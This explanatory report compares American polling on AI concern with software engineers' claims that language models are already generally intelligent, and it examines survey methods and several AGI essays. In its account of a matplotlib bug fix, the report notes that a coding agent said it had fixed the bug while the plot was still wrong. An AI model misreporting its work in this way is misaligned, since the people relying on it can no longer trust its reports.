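# Public skepticism toward AI and software engineers' belief that language models are generally intelligent

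## What is being compared when the public and software engineers disagree about AI?

In June 2026, 52% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. A vocal group of software engineers says that the AI programs they work with are already generally intelligent, meaning competent across many kinds of mental task, as people are. One person can hold both views, because concern is a feeling about what AI will do to people's lives, while calling AI generally intelligent is a judgment about what it can do. The two groups may also be judging different products, and pollsters reach them by different methods.

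### From language model to coding agent

The engineers' claim is about large language models (LLMs), but a person answering a poll question about "AI" may be thinking of facial recognition or driverless cars.

An LLM is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Given "the cat sat on the", for example, a model will almost certainly supply "mat" (Willison, *How coding agents work*). Larger models with more training data can complete a request for software in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers build these models. In pre-training, the model runs through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when its output is wrong. In post-training, developers refine the model. One method rewards answers that human raters prefer. Another uses verifiable rewards,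 which are based on results a computer can check automatically, such as whether a program passes its tests. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing power per question and helps most on hard problems.

A chatbot is an LLM that people use through a chat window. The model retains nothing between replies, so the surrounding software resends the whole conversation with every new message. Bengio and colleagues distinguish models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models of different sizes with web access, content filters and an interface. Two people who say they use ChatGPT may therefore be getting answers from different models.

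A coding agent is an LLM with access to files and a command line, so it can write, run and correct software over many steps. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a failing test. The LLM outputs text requesting a tool, such as a command that opens the relevant file. Ordinary software around the model, which Willison calls a harness, runs the command and adds the result to the conversation. The LLM then requests an edit and another run of the test, receives the error message and produces a different edit. This can repeat many times before the test passes. With a plain chatbot, the programmer gets a block of code and has to run and correct it by hand. Researchers measure agents' abilities by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person.

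Frontier models are the most capable ones available at a given time, and companies mostly keep them for paying customers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since October most paid plans have used GPT-6 Sol in the chat window, while the free plan and a basic paid plan called Go have used the lighter GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI describes a third model, Astra, as its most capable, and subscribers get limited use of it in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that the Plus plan covers 5 to 45 Astra messages in five hours, against 350 to 3,000 with Luna, which suggests that Astra costs much more to run. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, has similar restrictions. Its *Claude Fable models on your plan* lists the company's strongest public models for paid plans only, and they cost extra on the Pro plan.

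The typical contrast is between a light model that answers questions and a frontier model that carries out work, but there are exceptions. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* lists Codex as part of the free plan, within limits, and free users can also have the chatbot search the web, analyze a file or spend longer on a problem. Some subscribers, meanwhile, may only chat. A survey that records only whether someone "uses AI" doesn't capture these differences.

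### Four kinds of skepticism

People use the word "skepticism" for at least four attitudes to AI. One is doubt that AI is capable. This is a capability belief, a view of what AI can do, whether or not the person likes it. Another is low trust in outputs, which means reluctance to rely on what an AI system says or produces. Someone can believe that a chatbot is often brilliant and still check everything, because its errors are hard to predict. The useful standard is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system where it is right and checking it where it is often wrong. By that standard, a person can trust too much or too little.

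Institutional trust is confidence in the companies that build AI and the governments that regulate it. Expected harm refers to fears about what AI will do, for example to jobs or children.

Doubt about AI's capability, distrust of the companies that sell it, and fear of its effects depend on different facts, so one can rise while another falls. A better model may remove doubt about capability without reducing distrust of the company that sells it, and it may well increase fear, since a more capable system can replace more workers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Few people would fear that from a technology they expected to stay weak. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence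 (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, which is closest to expected harm, and its question doesn't mention what AI can do.

A hypothetical bookkeeper shows how the four can combine. She thinks AI is the most powerful technology of her lifetime, having watched a chatbot turn a pile of scanned invoices into a clean ledger in about a minute, and she uses it every working day. She also checks every total, because it once made up a supplier. She would like the government to slow AI development, because she thinks a slightly better version could threaten bookkeepers' jobs and doubts that the companies selling it care. Pew would count her as more concerned than excited. She would answer a question about capability much as the enthusiastic engineers do, and her answer to a question about use would classify her as an eager adopter. These answers are consistent, because her fear comes from her high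 opinion of the tool.

Some people use AI regularly without fully trusting it. *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, describes a survey in which the most common barrier to learning with AI was a lack of trust in the results. Among people who used AI every day, 38% named this barrier.

Confusing the four attitudes leads people to misjudge why the public distrusts AI. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* describes a University College London survey in which AI researchers tended to attribute public distrust to ignorance of the technology. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, worked on a survey of 3,513 British adults and concluded instead that people understood what AI might mean for society and that their opinions did not depend on technical knowledge. Lessons in how an LLM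 works could correct a mistaken belief about its capabilities, but they seem less likely to reassure the bookkeeper.

The engineers' belief about capability is also ambiguous when it is a belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, because definitions of AGI differ on how broad, reliable and independent a system must be. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares the companies' definitions. OpenAI's requires autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google's requires AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the mental abilities of a well-educated person as its standard and leaves out economic output. The AI researcher François Chollet focuses on how efficiently a system acquires skills on unfamiliar tasks, and some critics reject treating AGI as a yes-or-no matter. In *Definitional alignment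 before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that these definitions measure different quantities, so the same system can meet one and fail another.

### Who is in each group

In a national poll, the general public means all adults in the country, including those who have never used a chatbot. Software engineers write and maintain programs for a living, and the ones relevant here use AI tools in that work. AI researchers study or build AI systems. The groups overlap, because people who train models at AI companies are usually programmers too, and a large enough poll of the public will include a few software engineers and AI researchers.

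The engineers who say that LLMs are generally intelligent chose to speak up, so they are not a random sample of their profession. The contrast that opens this section is therefore between a national sample and some of the most outspoken members of one occupation, whose quieter colleagues may think differently.

Polls of "AI experts" don't show what software engineers think, because those experts are often not engineers. When Pew Research Center compared experts with the public, it made its own list of experts because there was "no definitive source of who is an AI expert", as one of its researchers told Communications of the ACM. Pew drew the list from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, and its final sample was 1,013 people living in the United States. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so the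 sample could include an ethicist who had presented a paper on fairness but not a programmer who worked with coding agents all day and had never spoken at a conference. Other surveys define experts differently, so "experts" in two polls may be quite different groups of people.

### How to read the surveys

To survey the public, Pew mails invitations to a random sample of home addresses, asking people to join a standing panel. It then weights their answers so that the group matches the adult population on education, party and other traits. Because nearly every adult has a chance of selection, this is a probability sample, and statisticians can generalize from it within a known margin of error. For Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, the margin was 1.8 percentage points either way. Pew could not do this for the AI experts, because nobody knows the make-up of that whole population. It left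 their answers unweighted, and the results describe only the people who replied.

An opt-in survey includes anyone who comes across it and chooses to answer. Stack Overflow recruits programmers this way every year, and in 2026 it posted an open invitation on its blog, *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026). Our World in Data, a research publication that charts the results, cautions that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey, so the respondents may not resemble developers in general. A large number of replies does not fix this. According to professional guidance quoted by the polling firm Langer Research Associates (2026), a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is misleading.

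Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* gave one questionnaire to three samples of each type in 2021, with 29,937 adults in all, and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government data. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who click through a survey for the reward without reading it. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 12% of adults under 30 in one opt-in sample claimed a license to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero.

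Those figures come from opt-in samples of the general population, so they don't apply directly to a survey of programmers. A developer survey probably has fewer fake responses but more self-selection, since programmers with strong feelings about AI, for or against, have more reason to fill one in. Probability panels have errors too, and all three in Pew's test overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that people who join panels are more civically engaged than people who don't.

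Answer options matter too. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 9% were more excited than concerned about AI, and 37% chose a middle option, "equally concerned and excited". Roser points out that a middle option draws many people and leaves fewer on the positive side. In a Quinnipiac poll that March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% more good than harm. Pew's 9% is lower than Quinnipiac's 34% partly because Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about effects, and partly because people with mixed views could choose the middle option in Pew's survey but had to pick a side in Quinnipiac's. Choosing the middle option doesn't necessarily mean indifference, since a person can be very excited and very worried. Counting that group, 46% of Pew's respondents reported at least as much excitement as concern, so the 9% should not be read as the share of Americans who see anything good in AI.

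Small changes of wording can reverse a poll result. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 33% chose domestic policy while 52% chose the war on terrorism. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* concludes that a comparison over time needs identical wording and a similar place in the questionnaire, and must take into account whether people answered by phone or online.

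Two numbers from differently worded questions do not make a trend, even when they come from the same organization. Until 2025 Stack Overflow asked developers whether they used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked about "AI tools or AI agents" in their role at work and gave them a list of tools to tick. Any rise or fall between those two years may partly reflect the new question rather than a change in programmers' habits. Pew's question about concern and excitement changed less. In 2021 it opened with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", while the 2026 version uses only "artificial intelligence (AI)". The answer options stayed the same and Pew treats the results as one trend, which seems reasonable, but comparisons with 2021 deserve a little more caution than those between later years.

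## How does the public feel about AI?

In November 2026, Max Roser of Our World in Data compared five surveys of US adults. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, a consistency that surprised him. He included only surveys that used probability samples. Quinnipiac University called randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four pollsters surveyed online panels whose members they had recruited at random, mostly by mail.

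| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | 9% positive, and a larger share negative |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, University of Pennsylvania | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | More negative answers than positive ones |
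| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | October 9–13 | 2,545 | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

Gallup, like Pew, offered a middle answer, and it too found only 9% on the positive side. Unlike the other two, Ipsos also measured how strongly people feel. At the extremes, negative answers outnumber positive ones by roughly eight to one. That ratio is imprecise because it relies on a rounded figure of 2%, but clearly very few Americans think AI is wonderful for society and a fair number think it is terrible.

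### The trend since 2021

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) contains Pew's full series, the longest of these. The first three columns of figures show how all adults feel about the increased use of AI in daily life, and the last four show the share of each age group that is more concerned than excited.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
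|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2021, people concerned about AI outnumbered those excited about it by about two to one, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Nearly all of that change happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when concern rose 14 points. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, giving the public access to a capable chatbot. This may have contributed to the jump, but a yearly poll can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the news coverage that came with it.

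Pew's change of wording may also have affected the answers, because the 2021 definition of AI mentioned recognizing speech or pictures. Someone who pictured dictation software in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2026 could have become more worried about AI without changing their mind about either.

Since 2023 the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small are within the surveys' margins of error. Opinion still changed during that time.

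### Age and party

Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. These changes roughly cancelled out. In 2023 the oldest adults were 19 points more likely than the youngest to be mainly concerned, and by 2026 the gap was 4 points. The margin of error is wider for one age group than for the whole sample, so a shift of two or three points within a group means little, but a 16-point rise among the young in two years is far too large to be chance.

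Excitement about AI has dropped in every age group since 2021, most steeply among young adults, from 25% to 11%. In another Pew survey, reported by the Indian news site ThePrint, 48% of Americans under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, the highest share of any age group, and 14% expected a positive one. Unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to be the cause, since most adults under 30 say they use chatbots. They are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as to say chatbots help it.

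The parties have changed places. In Pew Research Center (2025), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited stood at 31% in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Over the last two of those years the Republican share fell 9 points, to 50%, as Pew set out in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Republicans were therefore about 13 points more concerned than Democrats in 2023. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.)

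Party loyalty probably accounts for some of this. President Trump, who took office in January 2025, has said that the United States must have the world's most powerful AI systems, which may have made his supporters more favorable toward AI and his opponents less so. But Democratic concern had already risen 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president, so loyalty to a president can't be the whole explanation.

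The parties are much further apart on whether the country should lead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, which also draws on the June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader. The age gap was even wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving that answer, against 26% of those under 30. Yet the two age groups are about equally likely to be worried about AI in daily life.

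Political parties and age groups share some views on AI despite their differences. Only about one in ten people in either party are more excited than concerned about AI, and no more than 12% of any age group are. Majorities of every age group and both parties expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years (75% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI*).

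### Sex, education and use of chatbots

Half of men call American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 36% of women. When asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI, 29% of men and 37% of women said they weren't sure. Men were more likely than women to choose the United States (18% compared with 7%), but more men chose China (31%).

College graduates rate AI as more important than people without a bachelor's degree do, but they also expect more inequality from it. Half of graduates think it extremely or very important that the country leads in AI, compared with 39% of non-graduates, and 62% expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, compared with 46%.

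There is weaker evidence that graduates worry more about their own work. According to da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans found that half of college graduates regularly use AI tools and that these educated users were the most worried about losing jobs to AI. This is a brief second-hand account on a gadget site, so it deserves less weight than Pew's figures, but it is consistent with them. Graduates who do office work also have more reason than manual workers to notice what chatbots can do.

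Chatbot users have somewhat more definite opinions than non-users, but not more optimistic ones. In Pew's June survey, 28% of users were unsure whether the United States or China was ahead, compared with 38% of non-users. Users were also more likely to expect inequality between countries to grow (55% against 47%). Graduates probably make up a larger share of users, so part of that difference may come from education. Either way, these figures don't support the idea that people who try the tools stop worrying about the consequences.

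*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans are using chatbots more while their views of AI lean negative, including among young adults. The Next Web (2026) cites Pew figures showing that 21% of US workers use AI in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024, and that far more workers are worried than hopeful.

### What worsened during 2026

Pew ran a larger follow-up survey with more specific questions in October. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more Americans than before are worried that AI is moving too fast. Sharply more people now expect AI to have a negative effect on the environment and K-12 education over the next 20 years, and young adults drove both increases. Engadget's article on the report, *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026), adds that people are especially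 wary of what AI will do to the news and to human relationships.

This looks inconsistent with the trend table, where overall concern rose only from 50% to 52% between 2025 and 2026. The form of the older question probably explains much of the difference. Someone who was already "more concerned than excited" in 2023 could not report being more worried in 2026, because the question has no stronger answer. Questions about schools or the environment can still show the change, since someone may have had no fixed opinion about AI and schools until recently. Opinion may also have changed in the almost four months between the June and October surveys.

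Pew's sample is good by current standards. Park (2026) reports in *Methodology* that 5,273 of the 5,959 panel members Pew invited took part, a response rate of 88%, with a margin of error of plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. Interviewers reached 236 of them by telephone, which matters for a survey about technology because an online questionnaire misses people who are seldom online. Pew also sampled extra adults under 30 and weighted them back to their true share of the population, so the findings about young adults rest on more interviews than usual.

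But many people decline to join Pew's panel, and others leave. The cumulative response rate, which accounts for both groups, is 3%. Weighting can't correct for a trait nobody has measured, such as a general dislike of being questioned by institutions, and if that trait goes with hostility to AI, Pew's figures could understate the hostility. The 1.5-point margin of error covers only random sampling error. The agreement between Pew's panel and Quinnipiac's random phone calls is somewhat reassuring, since the two methods miss somewhat different people.

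### Too fast, but not to be stopped

Two polls in 2026 found that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that in February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, three in four said it was too fast. In September, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

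Eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll also thought the government should prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control, according to Labow's report for the center, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the same poll, describes concern about jobs in both parties and little confidence in either party to manage AI.

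CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* presented a poll in September 2026 in which Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. Pew's results on American leadership are consistent with this. In June, 77% of adults said it was at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while in February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. If opinion hardly changed between the two surveys, at least four in ten adults held both views.

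Those views are compatible, since a person may want every country to slow down and still prefer that their own lead, particularly if they think a rival is already ahead. More Americans believe that China is more advanced in AI (36%) than believe the United States is (12%).

### The fear that AI could threaten human survival

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival," with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

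Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That seems a fair reading, as long as it isn't treated as an estimate of how large the risk is. Concern depends on the stakes as well as the odds, so someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in two could both reasonably be very concerned, and the poll would count them the same way. The word "potentially" also makes it easier to agree.

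The 73% is well above the 52% who told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI in daily life. Even allowing for different pollsters and months, some people who are at least as excited as worried about AI must share the concern about survival.

People seldom fear extinction from a technology they expect to stay weak, but they might if governments had foolishly trusted a weak system with nuclear weapons. Quinnipiac's wording doesn't rule out that fear. Most Americans in the CBS poll had a different worry, that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That worry is about what the software might do, whatever its owners intend.

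However, the Quinnipiac question is about future systems, so it doesn't measure how capable people think today's models are. Someone can find the current ChatGPT unimpressive and still be very concerned about what its successors will do in 2040. Even so, the 73% is good evidence that the public doesn't dismiss AI as a toy.

### Where Americans are more favorable

The public is more favorable toward AI when the question names a particular use. In the CBS poll, pessimism about AI outweighed optimism overall, but Americans were optimistic about its contribution to scientific advances. In a 2024 Pew survey, 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, 24% on education, 23% on jobs, and 17% on the country as a whole. Among AI experts asked the same question, 56% expected a positive effect on the country.

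Public approval of AI in healthcare is conditional. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, used Pew's June 2026 survey to ask about specific tasks at the doctor's office. People were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical work if a human reviewed it. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding on health insurance claims. Asked how comfortable they were with AI being used for things like diagnoses and treatments, 60% said they were uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. About half thought AI would harm the relationship between patients and doctors, and about half thought it would make health information less secure. Roughly three in ten thought it could make care easier to get.

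Opinion was split on whether patients' health would improve or worsen, and young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022. Large shares had no view on many of these questions. The contrast between translating and ruling on an insurance claim is telling because both are largely text work that a language model could attempt. A refused claim can leave a patient with a bill they can't pay, so it is easy to see why people would want a person to be accountable for that decision.

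People also report personal benefits from AI. In Pew figures quoted in Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds*, 30% said chatbots made them more productive and 5% said less productive, while 21% said chatbots improved their creativity and 11% said they harmed it. So many Americans find AI helpful at work but have a low opinion of where the technology is heading. They are even more cautious about physical risk, and 71% of adults say they would not be comfortable riding in a driverless car.

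### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) reports on a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, in which about half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece had similar levels of concern, while South Korea had the lowest share of people who were mainly concerned, at 16%. "More excited than concerned" was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries, and in many of them the largest group felt both equally.

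Parts of Asia look much more favorable to AI when the question is worded differently. In 2024 Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, in Indonesia 80% and in Thailand 77%, compared with 39% in the United States. These gaps are too wide to be an accident of sampling, but the exact figures need care because Ipsos ran the survey online. In countries where fewer people are connected, an online sample tends to be more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole.

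## Which software engineers say that language models are generally intelligent?

A few people who write code every day have said publicly that AGI is here. But several of the best-known declarations of 2026 came from others, including an investment firm, the head of an AI startup and a novelist who also programs. No pollster seems to have asked a representative sample of engineers, so nobody knows how common the belief is among them.

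### What changed in late 2025

The claim spread after coding agents became much more dependable. OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 using verifiable rewards to train their models to write better code, especially inside the companies' own harnesses. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) says that the agents went "from often-work to mostly-work" that November. Programmers could now use one every day without spending most of their time fixing its mistakes.

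A modest gain in reliability makes a large difference over a long task. If an agent has to get 20 steps right and each step succeeds 90% of the time, it finishes about one attempt in eight. At 99%, it finishes about four in five. Real agents do better because they can read an error message and try again, but this arithmetic may partly explain why a gradual improvement felt sudden. On January 4, Willison (2026) described models getting slightly better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems became possible.

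Other programmers reported the same thing. *November Inflection* (2026) is by a programmer of almost four decades who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 and has shipped AI-written code since. Willison also collects such accounts on his blog, including one by Max Woolf, a self-described skeptic of coding agents, who began with simple scripts for collecting YouTube data and worked up to trying to rewrite a leading machine learning library in another language.

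According to *A Conflict of AI Visions* in RealClearBooks, technology commentators on X began to agree in the last days of 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. A series of updates to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompted this. The commentators used roughly OpenAI's definition of AGI. They saw the agent as a general system for doing things on a computer, so they thought that if it could build software, it might soon do almost any office work. That argument depends on other office work being no harder to automate than programming, and it may be harder.

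### The argument from finished work

Scott Shambaugh gives the most detailed account of what an agent did. Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes him as an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. For 15 years matplotlib had failed to draw three-dimensional scatter plots properly on a logarithmic scale, where each step along an axis multiplies the value (1, 10, 100). Shambaugh writes in The Shamblog's *Fifteen Years in Fifty Minutes* that he knew the 3D code well but not the code that handles scales. He had spent a full day on the bug and expected to need at least another week.

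On January 16, 2026, Shambaugh gave the problem to Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Opus 4.5. After 20 minutes the agent reported that it had fixed the bug, but the plot still looked wrong. Shambaugh replied that some transformations were missing, and ten minutes later the plot was wrong again. It took four or five rounds and 50 minutes in all to get it right. One obstacle was that choosing a logarithmic scale automatically triggered a transformation meant for flat charts, in a distant part of the code, so the software was stretching the data twice. Shambaugh then spent a few hours debugging and tidying the code before submitting it, and the fix is now part of matplotlib.

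He argues that AGI has arrived because the agent solved, in under an hour, a problem he couldn't easily solve himself in an area where he was plausibly the world's leading expert. He calls this "intelligence by any metric that matters." The story is good evidence that an agent can combine two specialties that the available human expert had not combined. It is weaker evidence of generality, since it is a single case from programming, which he tells because it was remarkable. About other fields, he says only that models are pushing into them. The agent also reported success while the plot was still wrong, and a person had to look at the plot to notice the error.

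Shambaugh acknowledges these limits. After Anthropic released its later model Claude Fable 5, he wrote that models still need steering, make things up often enough that people must fact-check them, and write worse prose than they did a year earlier. He uses "AGI" for a system even though he wouldn't leave it unsupervised.

The writer of *AGI is Here*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI safe, also works with the models every day to write code. The post dates from late February 2026, a little over two weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3. Its writer tried to recall what AGI would have meant in 2018 and settled on four abilities:

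- thinking, including new reasoning
- making plans
- achieving goals, including ones the system sets for itself
- being flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a person can do.

The writer considers the first three abilities hard to deny and the fourth debatable, because a chatbot can't make a peanut butter sandwich. The post attributes this to the harness and predicts that the existing models could make one, given a few weeks and some advances in robotics. It calls the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning a system just general enough to deserve the label, though it lacks things many people expected, such as the ability to keep learning. The fourth ability is the real test of generality, and the argument for it relies on a forecast about robots. "Attempt" is also a low standard, since a model that tried most tasks and failed at half of them might meet it.

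Both programmers are worried about AI as well as enthusiastic about it. The Alignment Forum writer fears that people are "nowhere near ready" for AGI, and Shambaugh thinks the models are dangerous for the same reasons they are astonishing. Both might well have told Pew they were more concerned than excited.

Matt Shumer, co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing tool, made the statement that reached the most people. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) reports that he published his essay on X on a Tuesday in February and that it had 73 million views by Thursday morning, according to X's own unreliable count. Shambaugh's *AGI Happened on January 16, 2026* has a blunter title, but a listing of it on the programmers' forum Hacker News shows two points and no comments. The public is much more likely to have seen the claim in an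 executive's warning than in an engineer's bug report.

In the *Fortune* version of *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) says he is no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves for four hours and comes back to a finished product. While he is away, an AI agent writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and changes whatever falls short. He calls AI "a general substitute for cognitive work" and warns that it will do the same to jobs in law, finance, medicine and other fields within a few years.

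*Fortune*'s version doesn't use the term AGI, though a general substitute for cognitive work would meet most definitions of it. Shumer's main evidence about other professions is that a managing partner at a large law firm told him using AI was like having a team of associates on call. Shumer runs an AI company and invests in AI. His account of his own working day may still be true, but he gives readers no way to check it.

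### The argument from the word "general"

Robin Sloan reached the same conclusion without relying on coding agents. He describes himself as a novelist and programmer who has worked with these technologies since 2016, and he once worked at Twitter. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, published on January 4, Sloan (2026) argues that people should read the term "AGI" plainly and emphasize "general". Developers built each earlier landmark system for one purpose. AlphaGo, for example, could only play the board game Go. They trained language models for one purpose too, predicting text, but the models could handle a huge range of requests, which surprised even the people who built them.

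Sloan therefore dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers published a paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. He says that GPT-3 outperformed specialized models on a wide range of language tasks, though it beat them on only some of the tests. He is sure that if someone had shown those researchers a laptop connected to the models of 2026, they would have called the models AGI. He suspects that companies now avoid calling their models AGI partly because a goal that keeps moving further away lets them justify asking for more money and electricity.

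Sloan admits that the models can't act in the physical world and that they still fail at many tasks on a screen, including the unfamiliar puzzles that interest François Chollet. He argues that a system can be general without being universal, which seems right, because no person can do everything either. But his standard sets no minimum level of skill. By his test, GPT-3 was AGI five years before coding agents became dependable, so someone can accept his argument and still think that today's agents are bad to work with.

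*2026: This is AGI*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, lowers the standard for AGI in a different way. It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", while acknowledging that its writers are investors with no authority to propose a technical definition. It argues that a system needs knowledge from pre-training, the ability to reason, and the ability to keep trying until it finds an answer, and that coding agents had recently supplied the last of these. In its hiring example, an agent takes 31 minutes to search job profiles, conference talks and social media, reject two of three finalists and draft an email to the third.

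The hiring example does go beyond programming, but it ends before anyone learns whether the candidate was interested or any good, so it shows a plausible process without showing that it worked. Sequoia concedes that agents still invent facts, lose track of what they are doing and sometimes confidently pursue the wrong approach. Sequoia also profits when people start AI companies, and the piece closes by urging founders to be more ambitious.

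After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, analysts at the research firm Forrester wrote *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, which says that Astra meets the definition of AGI that the firm had published 13 months earlier. The definition describes a system that is effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is the first of Forrester's four stages. Setting the definition in advance makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit a new model, but a system that works within one domain under close supervision is close to what many people would call narrow AI.

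### Engineers who disagree

Much of the published criticism responded to Shumer, and a good deal of it came from people who are not engineers. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, Nolan (2026) reports that Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian agreed with Shumer, while Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, called the essay "weaponized hype". Marcus objected that Shumer gave no data showing that AI can write complex apps without errors. The *Fortune* journalist Jeremy Kahn argued that software is unusually easy to automate because a computer can test it, and that other office work may be harder to automate. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accepted that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed but called Shumer's other conclusions irresponsible.

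Kahn's objection is the most useful of these because it concerns whether ability at coding extends to other work. Robert Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, treats the gap between "clean" and "messy" work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Shambaugh's bug was fairly clean, since anyone could see whether the plot was right. Hiring is messy because the employer may not know for a year whether they chose well.

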